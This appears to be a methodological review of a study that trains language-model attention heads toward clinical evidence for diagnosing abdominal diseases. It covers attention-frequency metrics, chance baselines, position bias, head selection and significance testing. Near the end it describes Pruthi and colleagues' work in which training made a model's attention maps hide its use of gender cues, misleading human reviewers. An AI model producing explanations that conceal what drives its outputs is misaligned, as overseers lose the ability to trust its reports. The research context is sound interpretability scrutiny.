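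The way the team picked the tuned models may have inflated their accuracies. The team trained five copies of each, holding out a different fifth of the first cohort each time, and tested the best copy on the second cohort. If "best" means best on the held-out English records, the choice is reasonable, though it hides how much the copies differ on the Chinese records. If it means best on the Chinese records, the accuracies are too high. The best of five copies is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard deviation of 3 points between copies, selection alone would add about 3.5 points to a tuned model's accuracy and nothing to an untuned model's.

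Models trained on English annotations still favoured informative segments in Chinese records, which counts in favour of the attention training. Li and colleagues argue that the training must have taught the models to attend to meaning rather than to particular words. This seems mostly right, since an attention head that responded only to the English word "tenderness" would not respond to its Chinese equivalent. However, numbers and abbreviations such as "WBC" can appear in both languages, so some of the transfer could come from this shared text.

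Comparing patients within one model would be a better test than comparing six models, because training, architecture and language would stay the same. For example, researchers could split the 106 pancreatitis patients by whether Qwen diagnosed them correctly, then check whether it attended to the relevant findings more often in the correctly diagnosed group. If the frequency were the same in both groups, it would be a poor guide to whether the model had diagnosed a patient correctly. A higher frequency in the correctly diagnosed group would be more encouraging, but it could also arise because some records state the findings more clearly, which makes the findings easier to attend to and the patient easier to diagnose.

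### Choices that change the count

Li and colleagues describe the measure in a few sentences and leave several choices unspecified. Some of these choices could change which model ranks first.

The main text describes taking the ten most attended *tokens* from each record, but a figure caption refers to the ten most attended *segments*. In the invented record, the ten tokens came from four segments. The record has only six clinical segments, so a list of ten segments could include them all, even the normal lipase result, which received little attention. The caption's method would favour short records, because almost all of their segments could be counted regardless of how much attention they received.

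Calculating N also requires deciding when two segments are the same. "White cell count 14.8" and "white cell count 15.2" could be one segment or two. If every exact value is its own segment, most laboratory results will occur only once in the dataset, so their frequency can only be 0 or 1. If all white cell counts are one segment, it combines normal and raised results, which mean different things to a doctor. A category such as "raised white cell count" avoids both problems, but someone then has to interpret each number.

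Segments are harder to count in Chinese text because it has no spaces between words. For example, the term for "right lower abdominal pain" (右下腹痛) contains the term for "abdominal pain" (腹痛), so attention to the last two characters could count towards the specific finding, the generic one or both. This ambiguity matters a great deal for a study that credits some models with attending to localised pain and faults others for attending to generic terms.

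The decision about which segments are trivial matters just as much. All 263 patients had abdominal symptoms, so a researcher might reasonably discard "abdominal pain" as uninformative, which would cut the invented record's list from four segments to three. Another might keep it because it is a real symptom. Discarding such generic terms would lower the scores of models that attend to them. It is safest to fix the rule before looking at any attention maps, or to have clinicians apply it without knowing which model produced which list. Li and colleagues do not say who made the decision or when.

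Applying the filter after selecting the ten tokens can also affect comparisons between models. In the invented record, the start marker, the instruction and punctuation took up four of the ten places. If another model ranked the clinical tokens in the same order but such material took up seven places, only three clinical tokens would remain, and the model would get lower frequencies. This could have affected Li and colleagues' results, since they observed that all the models attended to the task instructions. Removing the instructions and any attention sinks before selecting the ten tokens would separate how a model ranks tokens within the record from how much attention it gives to the record as a whole.

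The meaning of the result could depend on which heads are used. If the ten tokens come from the four Qwen heads that Li and colleagues trained to focus on clinical evidence, the higher frequencies largely reflect what those heads were trained to do. If the tokens come from an average over all the heads, those four have little effect, so a clear improvement would mean that the training had also changed other heads, which would be more interesting.

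*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists four sets of keys per layer, each shared by seven heads. If training changes the keys that one head uses, the attention of the other six can shift as well.

The ten tokens could also be chosen by total attention over everything the model wrote or by the highest weight at any single step. DeepSeek-distill normally writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it can reuse a finding from that reasoning without attending to the record again. Its lower frequencies may therefore partly reflect how it writes its answers, so they are weak evidence that it picks up fewer diagnostic cues than Qwen.

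Li and colleagues have published their experimental code, and MIMIC-IV is open to researchers who complete the required training, so other teams can try different rules on the MIMIC-IV cohort and see whether the ranking of the models changes. They can't test the published frequencies this way, because those come from Chinese records that are not public.

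## Normalising attention frequencies so that segments can be compared

The Inference Attention Frequency corrects for how often a segment occurs, but it is still biased towards long segments and can give a perfect score to a finding that appears in only two records.

Suppose that a hospital's records are all 600 tokens long, and that researchers take the ten most attended tokens from each. They count a hit for a segment when at least one of its tokens is among those ten. A 6-token finding, "pain in the right lower abdomen", occurs in 40 records and gets a hit in 28 of them. A 60-token paragraph about a scan occurs in 50 records and gets a hit in 45. Dividing hits by occurrences corrects for the paragraph appearing in more records, and gives rates of 0.70 for the finding and 0.90 for the paragraph. Some of the remaining difference comes from length, because the paragraph has ten times as many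 tokens that could produce a hit.

### Rare findings

A finding that occurs in two records and makes the list in both has a frequency of 1.00, higher than either of these segments. Two records are far too few to support that ranking. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, shows how uncertain the figure is:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the observed frequency, n is the number of occurrences, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00 for 2 hits out of 2, from 0.55 to 0.82 for the 6-token finding, and from 0.79 to 0.96 for the scan paragraph. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would have zero width for 2 hits out of 2.

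Without intervals, a list sorted by frequency tends to have rare findings at both ends. Researchers can set a minimum number of occurrences or sort by the lower end of the interval, which would put the rare finding last of the three.

The formula assumes that the occurrences are independent, which isn't true if several records come from one patient or several models read the same record. In *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, Basu (2026) analysed six models' answers to the same questions about patient records. Resampling whole questions, with all six answers kept together, gave intervals 4 to 18 percentage points wider than treating every answer as independent.

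### Length and chance

Dividing the frequency by the number of tokens in the segment corrects for length, but it penalises long segments too much. It gives 0.117 for the finding and 0.015 for the paragraph. Since a frequency cannot exceed 1, the highest possible value is 0.167 for a 6-token finding and 0.017 for a 60-token paragraph.

It is better to work out how often a segment would make the list if the top tokens fell at random:

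**E = 1 − C(N − N_S, k) / C(N, k)**

N is the number of tokens in the record, N_S is the number in the segment, and k is the number of top tokens. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the probability that all k tokens fall outside the segment. With k = 10, a random list would include at least one token from the finding about 10% of the time and at least one from the paragraph about 65% of the time. If records differ in length, researchers can calculate E for each record and take the average.

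| Measure | 6-token finding | 60-token paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Hits / occurrences | 28 / 40 | 45 / 50 |
| Frequency, F | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Expected by chance, E | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| F / E | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| F − E | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| (F − E) / (1 − E) | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Dividing by the frequency expected by chance, or subtracting it, reverses the ranking. But a long segment can't score high on either measure. Even if the paragraph appeared in the list for every record, its ratio would be only 1.5. The last row corrects for this by dividing the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, which puts the paragraph slightly ahead again.

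A per-token estimate supports the reversal. If every token in a segment had the same independent chance of making the list, the observed frequencies would imply a chance of about 18% for each token of the finding and 3.8% for each token of the paragraph. The average for the whole record is 1.7%. The model therefore seems to attend much more to each token of the finding, even though at least one token of the paragraph nearly always makes the list.

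Neighbouring words often score highly together, so the top tokens in real records tend to cluster. If all ten formed one unbroken run, a 60-token window placed at random in the record would contain at least one of them only 13% of the time, compared with 65% if they were scattered at random. Researchers can allow for this clustering by keeping the top tokens where they are in each record, sliding a window of the segment's length along the text, and counting how often it contains at least one of them.

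### Relative Attention per Token

Counting hits discards how much attention each token received. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used a measure that keeps this information, Relative Attention per Token (RAPT), to compare text and image tokens in models that process both. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDSYN*, applied it to complex clinical cases and defined it for each layer as

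**RAPT(S) = (Σ aᵢ) × N / N_S**

The sum runs over the tokens in segment S, and aᵢ is the attention on token i, averaged over the layer's heads. N is the number of tokens in the input, and N_S is the number in the segment. If attention were uniform, the segment would receive a share of N_S/N, so RAPT is its actual share divided by N_S/N. A RAPT of 0.6 means the segment's tokens receive, on average, 60% as much attention as the average input token.

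Suppose that in a 600-token input, the 6-token finding receives 5% of the attention and the 60-token paragraph receives 15%. The paragraph receives three times as much attention in total, but its RAPT is only 1.5 (0.15 × 600/60), while the finding's is 5.0 (0.05 × 600/6). RAPT corrects for the length of both the segment and the input, and it needs no top-ten cut-off.

It can also hide a short phrase inside a long segment. If the phrase "appendix dilated to 11 mm" took up five tokens and received 14% of the attention, with 1% spread over the paragraph's other 55 tokens, the phrase would have a RAPT of 16.8, but the paragraph's RAPT would still be 1.5. A researcher who treats whole imaging reports as segments could conclude that a model gives them little attention when its attention is concentrated on the key result.

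Attention sinks distort the average in the denominator. If the first token takes 46.7% of the attention, as in Qiu and colleagues' model, the other 599 tokens have an average RAPT of about 0.53. A segment with a RAPT of 0.8 then looks neglected, although its tokens receive 1.5 times as much attention as the average token outside the sink. The formula also assumes that all attention falls on the input, so researchers who take weights from partway through an answer need to rescale the weights on the input to add up to 1.

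Liu and colleagues calculated RAPT separately for each layer. Image tokens received less attention per token than text tokens in every layer, but the balance shifted towards images in deeper layers, which a single average over all layers would have hidden.

### Where a finding appears

RAPT makes no allowance for a segment's position. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. Documents at the beginning and end received more attention per token than those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled them. Hsieh and colleagues modelled the attention on document x in position k as

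**Attn(x, k) = rel(x) + bias(k) + noise**

where rel(x) is the document's relevance and bias(k) is the effect of its position. To remove the position effect, they put a dummy document in the same position and subtracted its attention:

**Calibrated attention = Attn(x, k) − Attn(dummy, k)**

They then ranked the documents by attention in cases where the relevant one was in the middle. The relevant document ranked in the top three 21% of the time before the correction and 68% afterwards. Three documents chosen at random from the 20 would include it 15% of the time, so the uncorrected attention was only slightly better than chance.

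The additive model is only approximate. When one document received more attention than another in the same position, it also did so in a different position 72% of the time, whereas a purely additive model without noise would predict 100%. The correction also requires a lot of computation, because it takes one run for every position (*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, 2026). With 30 segments per record, Li and colleagues' 263 outpatient records would need 7,890 extra runs for each language model.

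A cheaper method estimates the position effect from the prompt itself. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, a paper produced largely by an automated research system, set aside the documents with the most attention and fitted a curve b(p) to the rest. They then either subtracted the curve from each document's attention or divided by it:

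**a − b(p) or a / b(p)**

The team used the corrected scores to move relevant documents towards the end of the prompt. For a model with a strong bias towards late text, this raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.8%, although sorting the documents five times by uncorrected attention reached 70.7%. For a second model it changed nothing, probably because sorting by uncorrected attention already placed the relevant document almost last on average. The gain for the first model may be overestimated because the team chose the settings using the test data.

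Fitting a curve doesn't suit most clinical records, because the same kind of content tends to appear in the same position. A note may always run from the history to the examination, the laboratory results and the scan. If a model attends strongly to scans because they are informative, a curve fitted to these notes will remove that attention as if it were an effect of coming last. A dummy segment avoids this problem, as does reordering the sections, provided the new order still makes sense.

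### Position effects differ between models and prompts

Recent studies have found quite different position effects, so measuring the effect once and reusing the correction may not be reliable. Most of these studies move a relevant passage around the input and check the model's answers, which measures accuracy rather than attention.

*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) moved one relevant document through ten positions for 800 questions. A transformer with 2.8 billion parameters was 5.2 points more accurate when the document was at the beginning than in the middle, and 7.5 points more accurate when it was at the end. Two models of similar size, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using attention, were more accurate than in the middle only when the document was at the end. Prompt wording mattered as much as the type of model. In a test with 200 questions,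 a different template cut the transformer's advantage at the beginning from 7.0 points to 0.5.

Position bias also depends on the length of the input. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested inputs that filled different fractions of a model's context window (the most text it can process at once). When the input filled up to half of the window, models did best with relevant text at the beginning or end. With longer inputs, the advantage at the beginning faded, and accuracy was higher the closer the relevant text was to the end. These results may not apply to short notes, because the shortest inputs filled 6% of the window, while a 600-token record fills less than 1% of a 128,000-token window. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that accuracy tests can't isolate a model's own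 position bias, because task difficulty and text length also affect the results.

Some studies find no disadvantage for information in the middle of the context, or find one elsewhere. In *Lost at the End* (2026), which used questions about images and text, accuracy fell from 45.2% with the relevant passage first to 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it at the end. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no loss in the middle when a Claude model looked up facts identified by a drug, a target and a test, even with 97.5% of the context window filled. A named and dated laboratory result may be more like these facts than like a passage of patient history. Since recall can be better at either end, Rizwan and colleagues use a signed measure, recall near the question minus recall at the opening.

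The evidence from real patient records that position affects accuracy is weaker than it looks. Basu found that accuracy was 59.5% when the answer lay 20–30% of the way through the record and 37.6% when it lay 70–80% of the way through. Basu calls this gap of 21.9 points large, but it compares the best and worst of ten groups, which would differ by chance even if position had no effect. The intervals for these two groups imply standard errors of about 7 points. If all ten groups had the same true accuracy and standard errors of that size, the average gap between best and worst would be about 21 points.

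Basu found a difference of only 2.0 points between the middle 40% of the record and the rest. The study also left each answer where it was in the record, so the groups contained different questions, and some may have been harder.

### Subtracting attention under a content-free prompt

Instead of correcting for each known bias separately, researchers can run the model again with a prompt that asks nothing. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, ranked documents by the attention they received while the model processed a search query. They then replaced the query with "N/A" and subtracted the new score of each token j from the original:

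**s(j) = s(j, query) − s(j, "N/A")**

They then dropped any token whose result was more than two standard deviations below its document's mean, and added up the remaining results. In the "N/A" run, attention favoured documents at the beginning and end, and in one example it favoured titles, names and punctuation within documents, so the subtraction reduces several biases. Without the subtraction, the average ranking score fell from 57.1 to 50.0 on two datasets, and from 64.3 to 58.2 on two that required information from several documents. The second run added only about 30% overhead, because the model could reuse its processing of the documents.

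In a prompt for diagnosis, the patient record would come first and the question last. Suppose that "pain in the right lower abdomen" receives 0.050 of the attention when the model processes the question and 0.020 when it processes "N/A" in place of the question, while a full stop receives 0.030 and 0.029. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves 0.030 for the finding and only 0.001 for the full stop, although their original scores were fairly close. Researchers should compare attention from the prompt rather than from the answer, because the model will write different answers to the two prompts.

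"N/A" often marks a missing result in a medical record, so it may not be neutral, and it would be sensible to try several neutral prompts. The subtraction can also remove attention that reflects clinical importance. If the model attends to a dangerously high potassium level whatever the question, the method will treat much of that attention as bias.

*ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, even after the subtraction, attention still favours words that also appear in the query, and a few tokens still receive most of it. If a prompt asks the model to choose between appendicitis, cholecystitis and pancreatitis, the phrase "no history of pancreatitis" could score highly just because it repeats a word from the prompt.

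Tian and colleagues reduce the scores of query words that appear in many of the documents by multiplying them by

**w = log((D + 1)/(d + 1)) / log(D + 1)**

where D is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. A word in all 100 of 100 documents gets a weight of 0, and a word in only one gets 0.85. They also raise the scores of documents whose attention is spread over many tokens. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the two changes together raised the average ranking score from 48.5 to 49.3. The second change seems wrong for laboratory results, where the one token that contains the abnormal number may deserve nearly all of the attention.

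### Competition, dilution and tokenisers

Because the list holds only ten tokens, how often a segment appears in it depends partly on the other segments in the record. If a hospital adds a detailed scan report to its records and five of the top ten tokens fall in it, only five places remain for everything else. The frequency of "nausea" can then fall even if its rank among the tokens outside the report is unchanged. RAPT has a similar limitation, because a larger share of attention for one segment leaves less for the others.

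Longer records lower the frequency of every segment. If ten top tokens fall at random, the chance that at least one lands in a 6-token finding is 0.10 in a 600-token record, 0.05 in a 1,200-token record and 0.01 in a 6,000-token record. A model could appear to attend less to clinical findings at one hospital just because doctors there write longer notes. Taking the top 1% of tokens instead of the top ten would keep the chance close to 0.06 at all three lengths.

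Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between models and treat languages differently. This affects the chance of a random hit on the finding mainly when the finding and the rest of the record are split unevenly. If a tokeniser breaks up rare medical terms so that the finding doubles to 12 tokens while the record grows only from 600 to 660, the chance rises from 0.10 to 0.17. If it instead splits all text into 50% more tokens, the chance hardly changes, because the finding and the record grow in proportion. Tokeniser differences probably matter little for Li and colleagues' comparison, since both models come from the Qwen family, but they would matter more for comparing a model's frequencies on English and Chinese records.

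Filtering also changes the chance baseline. Suppose researchers choose the top ten tokens and then discard instructions and punctuation, which leaves six top tokens among 500 clinical ones. The chance of a random hit is then 0.07 for the finding and 0.54 for the paragraph, down from 0.10 and 0.65. A study that filters its top tokens but calculates chance from the full record will therefore underestimate how far both segments exceed chance.

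### What a study should report

Li and colleagues do not describe a length correction, a chance baseline or intervals for their attention frequencies. A fuller report of the invented finding would need only a few more numbers: it appeared in the list for 28 of 40 records (0.70, 95% interval 0.55 to 0.82), it was 6 tokens long in records of 600 tokens, and a random list would have included it 10% of the time. The study should also include its rules for counting and filtering.

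Researchers should repeat the count with other cut-offs, recalculating the random hit rate each time. For the 60-token paragraph, this rate is 0.41 with the top five tokens and 0.88 with the top 20. With 20, a model that made no distinction between segments would usually have at least one top token in the paragraph, so researchers could learn very little from a high frequency.

The prompt should be checked in the same way. Behera and colleagues recommend testing several prompts and reporting results for every position instead of one overall score. They also keep all the results for a question together when they calculate intervals. An attention study could do this by resampling whole patients and comparing models on the same patients each time. If rewording the question or reordering the record changes which of two findings ranks higher, the study should report both rankings.

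## Selecting attention heads and training them to focus on clinical evidence

Li and colleagues trained their most accurate models to attend to the right findings, so the models' attention to those findings is weaker evidence of how they reason. They first marked the clinical evidence in each record and looked for heads whose attention already peaked on it, then added a penalty to train attention toward that evidence. Accuracy rose, but the penalty contributed only about one percentage point.

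### Marking the evidence

Li and colleagues started from clinical guidelines for the three diseases and listed the findings that doctors use to diagnose them. This list, which they call the Clinical Etiology Schema, covers physical examination, laboratory tests and radiology reports.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model checked each record against the list. It copied the relevant words for every finding that was present and wrote "No" for every one that was absent. The researchers corrected its output by hand, then put start and end markers around each piece of evidence, with a different pair for each of the three categories.

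This procedure may leave out evidence against a diagnosis. If the list contains "raised lipase", the annotating model would write "No" for the patient in the invented emergency note, and the normal lipase result would get no markers. The training would then draw attention away from the best evidence against pancreatitis.

The example in the annotating model's prompt also wrongly abbreviates "right upper quadrant" as "RLQ", which stands for right *lower* quadrant. Pain in the upper quadrant suggests the gallbladder and in the lower one the appendix, so the manual corrections mattered.

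### Finding heads that peak on evidence

To choose heads, the team gave each model a set of records together with the correct diagnoses, and asked which "key etiologies" supported each diagnosis. They used 120 records for each disease and 40 mixed ones. While the model wrote its explanation, they noted where each head's attention peaked. The Etiology-Aware Score of head h is

**EAS(h) = peaks of h on marked evidence / number of marked tokens**

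with a separate score for each category of evidence. A head with 300 peaks on laboratory evidence, in records with 1,500 marked laboratory tokens, would score 0.20. The divisor is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect how heads rank within a category.

The paper describes the count in two ways. In the prose, it covers the peaks at every step of generation, but in the printed algorithm, each record adds at most one point, depending on where the head's single largest weight falls. Suppose an explanation is 50 tokens long. One head peaks on laboratory evidence at 30 of the 50 steps, but its largest weight falls on the start-of-text marker. Another head peaks on evidence only once, and that peak is its largest weight. The two heads score 30 and 1 under the prose description, and 0 and 1 under the algorithm.

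The algorithm also cannot apply to the full table of attention weights. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, the highest possible. Every head's maximum would therefore be on the first token, and every score would be zero. The team presumably used only the weights from generated tokens.

The score resembles an earlier one for "retrieval heads". In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), which Li and colleagues cite, a model must find a short sentence hidden in a long text. A head scores when it copies, meaning that its attention peaks on a token in the hidden sentence just as the model writes that token. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this method can miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason about a passage.

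Li and colleagues drop the copying condition, so a head can score by attending to a lipase result while the model writes "inflamed pancreas". But a head that attends to any numbers could also score highly on laboratory evidence. *ATTNPO* (2026) compares each head's average attention per token on essential and redundant reasoning steps to find heads that attend more to the essential ones. A clinical version could check for heads that attend to any numbers by testing whether each head attends more to marked laboratory results than to unmarked ones.

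In Qwen, the ten best heads were nearly the same for all three diseases. The Jaccard similarity between lists (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) was mostly above 0.8, which means that at least nine of the ten heads matched. Li and colleagues interpret the overlap as a stable ability to perceive evidence across diseases. But heads that respond to the format of a laboratory report would overlap in the same way. DeepSeek-distill's lists overlapped less, especially for laboratory tests and radiology.

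The team then selected the two "most prominent" heads for physical examination and laboratory tests, and two for radiology. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for retrieval heads, which selects every head above a fixed threshold.

Neither selection procedure shows that the chosen heads affect the model's answer. The 2024 retrieval study tested this separately by switching heads off. Without the top retrieval heads, the model often failed to find the hidden sentence and made up information, while switching off random other heads had no effect. Li and colleagues report no such test. They also selected their heads using a task in which the model already had the diagnosis, and the heads that help it justify a diagnosis may not be the ones that help it reach one.

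### The attention loss

During fine-tuning, the team measured how much of each selected head's attention fell on the marked evidence and penalised the rest:

**Loss = diagnosis loss + (λ/2) · (1 + cos(πe/E)) · (1 − mean share on evidence)**

The diagnosis loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers, slightly softened so that the model doesn't become overconfident. λ sets the strength of the attention penalty, e is the current training step and E is the total number of steps.

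If the four heads put 30%, 20%, 10% and 20% of their attention on evidence, the mean share is 0.20. The penalty is then 0.80λ at the start of training, 0.40λ halfway through and zero at the end. Li and colleagues reduce the penalty over training to keep the model from focusing too narrowly on particular passages. A trained model's focus on evidence has therefore lasted through a final period when the loss depended almost entirely on whether answers were correct, which suggests that the focus at least doesn't reduce accuracy.

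The share itself is uncertain, because the prose and the printed formula differ again. The prose divides attention on a finding by the head's total attention. In the formula, the total starts at the finding's own first token, i, so it leaves out everything earlier in the record. An invented input shows the difference:

| Part of the input, in order | Attention | Share in the prose | Share in the formula |
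|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.50 | – | – |
| pain in the right lower abdomen | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| other text | 0.30 | – | – |
| appendix dilated | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

In the formula, a finding at the very end has a perfect share no matter how little attention it gets, so the loss would not train the model to attend to it. The formula may contain a misprint, and the team's published code could show whether it does.

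The version in the prose has a milder problem, which is that it favours early findings because it counts attention from every position in the input. In a 600-token input, a finding that starts at token 500 can receive at most 17% of the total attention. Scans usually come near the end of a record, so attention to them would count as low in the loss even when the heads attend to them as much as they can.

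### How much the attention loss adds

Li and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on the Consistent Diagnosis Cohort, the 2,143 American hospital patients:

| Fine-tuning | Qwen | DeepSeek-distill |
|---|---|---|
| No markers, no attention loss | 91.6% | 82.2% |
| Markers only | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Markers and attention loss on selected heads | 95.4% | 90.9% |
| Markers and attention loss on all heads | 73.9% | 74.2% |

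Most of the improvement comes from the markers, which add 2.6 points for Qwen and 8.0 for DeepSeek-distill. The attention loss adds 1.3 and 0.7 points, or about 27 and 16 patients.

These small net gains hide larger changes for individual diseases:

| Correctly diagnosed | Qwen, markers only | Qwen, with attention loss | DeepSeek-distill, markers only | DeepSeek-distill, with attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
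| Appendicitis | 99.5% | 98.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Cholecystitis | 94.0% | 90.1% | 94.6% | 84.8% |
| Pancreatitis | 84.3% | 96.7% | 69.2% | 84.2% |

With the attention loss, DeepSeek-distill correctly diagnosed about 81 more patients with pancreatitis and 64 fewer with cholecystitis. Li and colleagues note that pancreatitis had the fewest cases, and argue that the loss keeps the diagnoses balanced and helps the model learn fine distinctions. The loss may also have made the models more likely to answer "pancreatitis" in doubtful cases. Giving pancreatitis cases more weight in the ordinary diagnosis loss might have the same effect without attention training. Still, both models improved slightly overall, with macro-F1 (an average over the three diseases that also counts false alarms) rising by nearly two points.

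The sharp fall in the last row of the first table is weak evidence that the team chose the right heads, because in that test they penalised all 784 heads instead of four. They also assigned the heads to categories by layer, with the first quarter of the layers going to physical examination, the middle half to radiology and the rest to laboratory tests. A better comparison would penalise four heads picked at random.

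The form of the loss may also explain the fall. *CAT* (2025) trains the average attention over all layers and heads, but only requires relevant tokens to get at least a set multiple of the average attention on the others. Li and colleagues' loss penalizes the model until all attention is on the evidence. Applying it to every head would disrupt heads needed for other tasks, such as tracking grammar.

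Even the one-point gain may not depend on clinical evidence. Other researchers had improved models that answer questions about images by training them to use the image regions that people looked at. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) got similar improvements from random regions. They concluded that the extra training helped by keeping the models from relying too heavily on patterns in the questions, not by teaching them to look in the right places. Li and colleagues do not report an equivalent control, which would train the four heads on random stretches of each record. With a gain this small, the result of that control could change the conclusion.

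### Significance tests and conflicting figures

Li and colleagues compared their full method with standard fine-tuning and with the untuned models, overall and for each disease. Of the 16 comparisons, 14 have a P value of 0.0312, the smallest that their one-sided signed-rank test can give with five folds. If neither method were better, the new one would still score higher in all five folds with a probability of 1/2⁵, or 1/32. The test gives this P value whenever the new method scores higher in every fold, whether by 0.1 points or by 20.

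The full method was consistently better on this cohort, although the folds are not independent because they share much of their training data. But none of the 16 tests compares the full method with markers alone, so they can't show that the attention loss made a difference.

The paper also reports two different accuracies for DeepSeek-distill on pancreatitis, 73.3% in the text and 84.2% in the ablation table. The table is probably right, because its figures for the three diseases combine to the reported overall accuracy of 90.9%, and 84.2% fits the stated gain of 29.5 points over standard fine-tuning.

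For Qwen, the full method beats standard fine-tuning by about 4 points overall if the table is right, and by about 10 if the text is. Going by the gains reported in the text, standard fine-tuning scored about 74% for cholecystitis and 73% for pancreatitis. The run without markers scored 85% and 86%, although Li and colleagues call it comparable to standard fine-tuning.

### Whether the test records had markers

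Li and colleagues don't say clearly whether the test records also contained the markers, which matters because the markers account for most of the gain. They write that the markers work "without introducing explicit task-specific labels at inference time", which could mean that the test records had no markers, or only that the markers don't name a disease.

If the test records had markers, the models got a lot of help, because a much larger model and human reviewers had already picked out the relevant passages. A hospital would have to do the same for every new patient. The comparison with standard fine-tuning would also be unfair, since the models trained that way worked from plain records.

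If the test records had no markers, the result is more impressive, because the models learned something from marked text that they could apply to plain text. Either way, the markers would not directly reveal the diagnosis, because the annotation prompt does not include it.

### When attention becomes a training target

Li and colleagues also report an Inference Focus Score, which measures how strongly a model attends to the annotated evidence during diagnosis. The attention-trained version of each model scored highest for all three diseases. Like the attention frequencies, these scores mainly confirm that the training worked, because the loss rewarded almost exactly what the score measures.

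An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose that, without attention training, 80% of models that reason well focus on the right findings, compared with 40% of models that reason badly. Seeing this focus then doubles the odds that a model reasons well. If attention training raises both figures to 95%, seeing this focus no longer changes the odds.

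A model could easily learn to focus on evidence without using it. The loss depends only on the attention weights of four heads, so it could fall even if their value vectors are too small to matter or later layers don't use their output. The four heads could attend to the lipase result while the other 780 base the diagnosis on a hospital's habitual phrasing.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that training can separate attention from use. They did the reverse of what Li and colleagues did, penalising models for attending to words that the models needed:

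**Penalty = −λ log(1 − attention on the forbidden words)**

In one task, a model had to identify the gender of the person in a short biography, and the pronouns alone determined the correct label. BERT, an early transformer from Google, normally put 80.8% of its attention on the pronouns and got every answer right. When training penalised attention to the pronouns, that share fell below 0.001%, but accuracy was 99.9%. A BERT model trained without the pronouns reached only 72.8% accuracy, so the penalised model must have been using them.

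Other models in the study show how this can happen. In a recurrent network, information about the pronouns had already moved to neighbouring words before the attention step, so the network still got more than 99% of the answers right when Pruthi and colleagues set all remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. A simpler model could not move information between words, so it learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, and a tiny attention weight was then enough.

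The resulting attention maps also misled people. Three graduate students examined maps from models that classified people as physicians or surgeons, partly by gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions, but 0% of the predictions from a penalised model that relied on gender just as much. They still rated the penalised model's maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones.

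On a sentiment task, the penalty caused two smaller models to lose much of their accuracy along with their attention to the relevant sentences, although BERT did not. Pruthi and colleagues also showed only that a model can use words without attending to them, whereas Li and colleagues' models may attend to text without using it. Still, Pruthi and colleagues' experiment makes it hard to assume that attention matches use once training targets attention directly.

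Training sometimes makes attention weights better match the words that influence a model's output. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) trained attention on the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for a judgement. This improved the match on one collection of texts but not on another, possibly because the annotators had marked long passages with redundant words. For clinical evidence, marking short, precise phrases might therefore work better than marking whole sentences, but researchers would need to test whether the trained model uses the marked text.

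Making an attention map look convincing is much easier than making it faithful to how the model reasons. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) found that supervision could make attention look somewhat more like human reasoning without reducing accuracy, which is useful if the aim is a readable display.

Li and colleagues have become more careful about what their scores mean. In the first version of their paper, they used the names Reasoning Focus Score and Reasoning Attention Frequency, and claimed that the model "internalizes clinically credible reasoning patterns". In the later version, they replace "Reasoning" with "Inference" in both names and caution that higher scores do not show stronger abstract reasoning. However, they still say in the abstract that the results suggest more "clinically consistent" use of evidence, and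 attention scores can't establish that a model uses the evidence it attends to.

They also compared the models' written explanations with reference texts using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences. The attention-trained Qwen model scored higher than the other versions for cholecystitis and pancreatitis, and slightly lower than the untuned model for appendicitis. The attention loss did not directly reward similarity to the reference texts, so the ROUGE-L scores are more independent evidence than the focus score. But a model can produce the expected wording without having used the findings it mentions to reach its diagnosis.

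### Learning from another model's attention

Attention targets can come from word statistics as well as from guidelines. *Collaborative Graph Learning with Auxiliary Text for Temporal Event Prediction in Healthcare* (2021) penalised a network when its attention to clinical notes differed from TF-IDF weights, which are high for words that are common in one note but rare in others. This method needs no annotators, but a rare word is not necessarily good evidence.

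Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, used another model as the guide. They trained language models to predict whether hospital patients would die or be readmitted, based on repeated measurements such as laboratory results. The "expert" in their method is Concare, a small transformer built for health records. The language model breaks the question into smaller ones, answers them, gives its prediction and lists the features it considers important. Its reward is

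**R = λ · R(prediction) + (1 − λ) · R(attention)**

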